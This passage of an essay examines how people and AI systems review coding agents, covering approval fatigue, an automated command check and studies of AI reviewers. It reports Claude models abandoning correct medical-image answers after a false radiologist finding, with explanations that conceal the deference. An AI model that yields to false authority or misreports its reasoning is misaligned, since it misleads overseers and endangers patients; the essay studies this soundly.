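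People who receive too many requests may also stop reviewing them. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which users gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. About a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with the permission checks switched off.

An employer could ask reviewers to make fewer, more important decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes but only 3 per cent of its requests to take particular actions. Plans may simply need changing more often, but a plan also gives the reviewer something worth thinking about while it is still easy to change.

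### Second reviewers and unaided work

As with readers and CAD, a second reviewer helps most if they catch what the first one misses. An employer could use the planted-error results to find pairs of reviewers who miss few of the same errors. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 errors, we would expect them to have about four misses in common if their mistakes were unrelated, but they may miss the same 20, and then the second reviewer adds nothing. The second reviewer should record a decision before seeing the first one's, because seeing it may lead them to make the same mistakes.

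The benefit of having reviewers do some work without AI is less certain. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". The worry is plausible, but studies of colonoscopy have produced conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill in this way, and none of them involved people who review agents. A company might reasonably try unaided work for a few hours a month, since doing it regularly would at least let the employer see whether a reviewer's own ability was declining.

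### Letting machines do the reviewing

An automated check may be better than a person at approving routine commands. Anthropic ran one on the dangerous commands it had shown its testers, and the check blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 per cent. It blocked about as many late in a session as early. The company now uses this check by default for many customers, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

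Anthropic sells the product, and the article does not report how often the check blocked harmless commands in this test, but the gap is too wide for a modest bias to explain. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so adding human review to the check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the check caught and 5 per cent of those it missed, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch.

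More attentive people might have done better on those 116. An employer choosing someone to review commands after an automated check should judge candidates by how many of the check's misses they catch. Their score on all errors would mostly reflect commands the check would have stopped anyway.

AI reviewers seem less dependable when spotting an error requires knowledge of the business. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI models looked for one planted bug in each of several short programs. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. When recognising the bug required knowledge that was not in the code or its description, detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the bug and the model. With only five programs in each experiment, the average detection rate is uncertain, but the results suggest that employers should test a machine reviewer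 on the errors they fear, just as they would test a person.

Such a test is still needed when there are several AI reviewers. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which used AI models to judge answers to unsolved problems in mathematics and physics, cautions that the judges may make the same errors, so their agreement does not show how often they are wrong.

An AI reviewer can also give in to other people's mistakes. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about medical images. After each model answered, the researchers gave it a false finding, attributed either to an image-analysis tool or to a radiologist, and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer.

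The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, gave up one of 13 correct answers when the false finding came from the tool, but ten of 13 when it came from the supposed radiologist. The weakest model gave up most of its correct answers in both cases. Opus 5's resistance to the tool is less impressive than it looks, because the model seems to have ignored the tool. It gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong.

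The models' explanations also did not reveal what had happened. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that the patient's diaphragm had a normal curve. After reading the radiologist's false claim, it reported that the curve had been lost. A manager who read only the final explanation would have thought that the model had reached its own conclusion from the image.

This pilot used 20 questions, and its main comparison is flawed. The models had to request the tool's finding, which arrived as structured data, whereas the radiologist's claim appeared unprompted as ordinary text. The difference in results may therefore have nothing to do with respect for radiologists. Whatever the cause, a company that replaces its human reviewers with an AI system should have the system record a verdict before it sees anyone else's opinion, and keep that first verdict on file. The company should also include false statements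 from colleagues among the errors it uses to test the system, because a reviewer that catches the agent's mistakes may still accept a person's.
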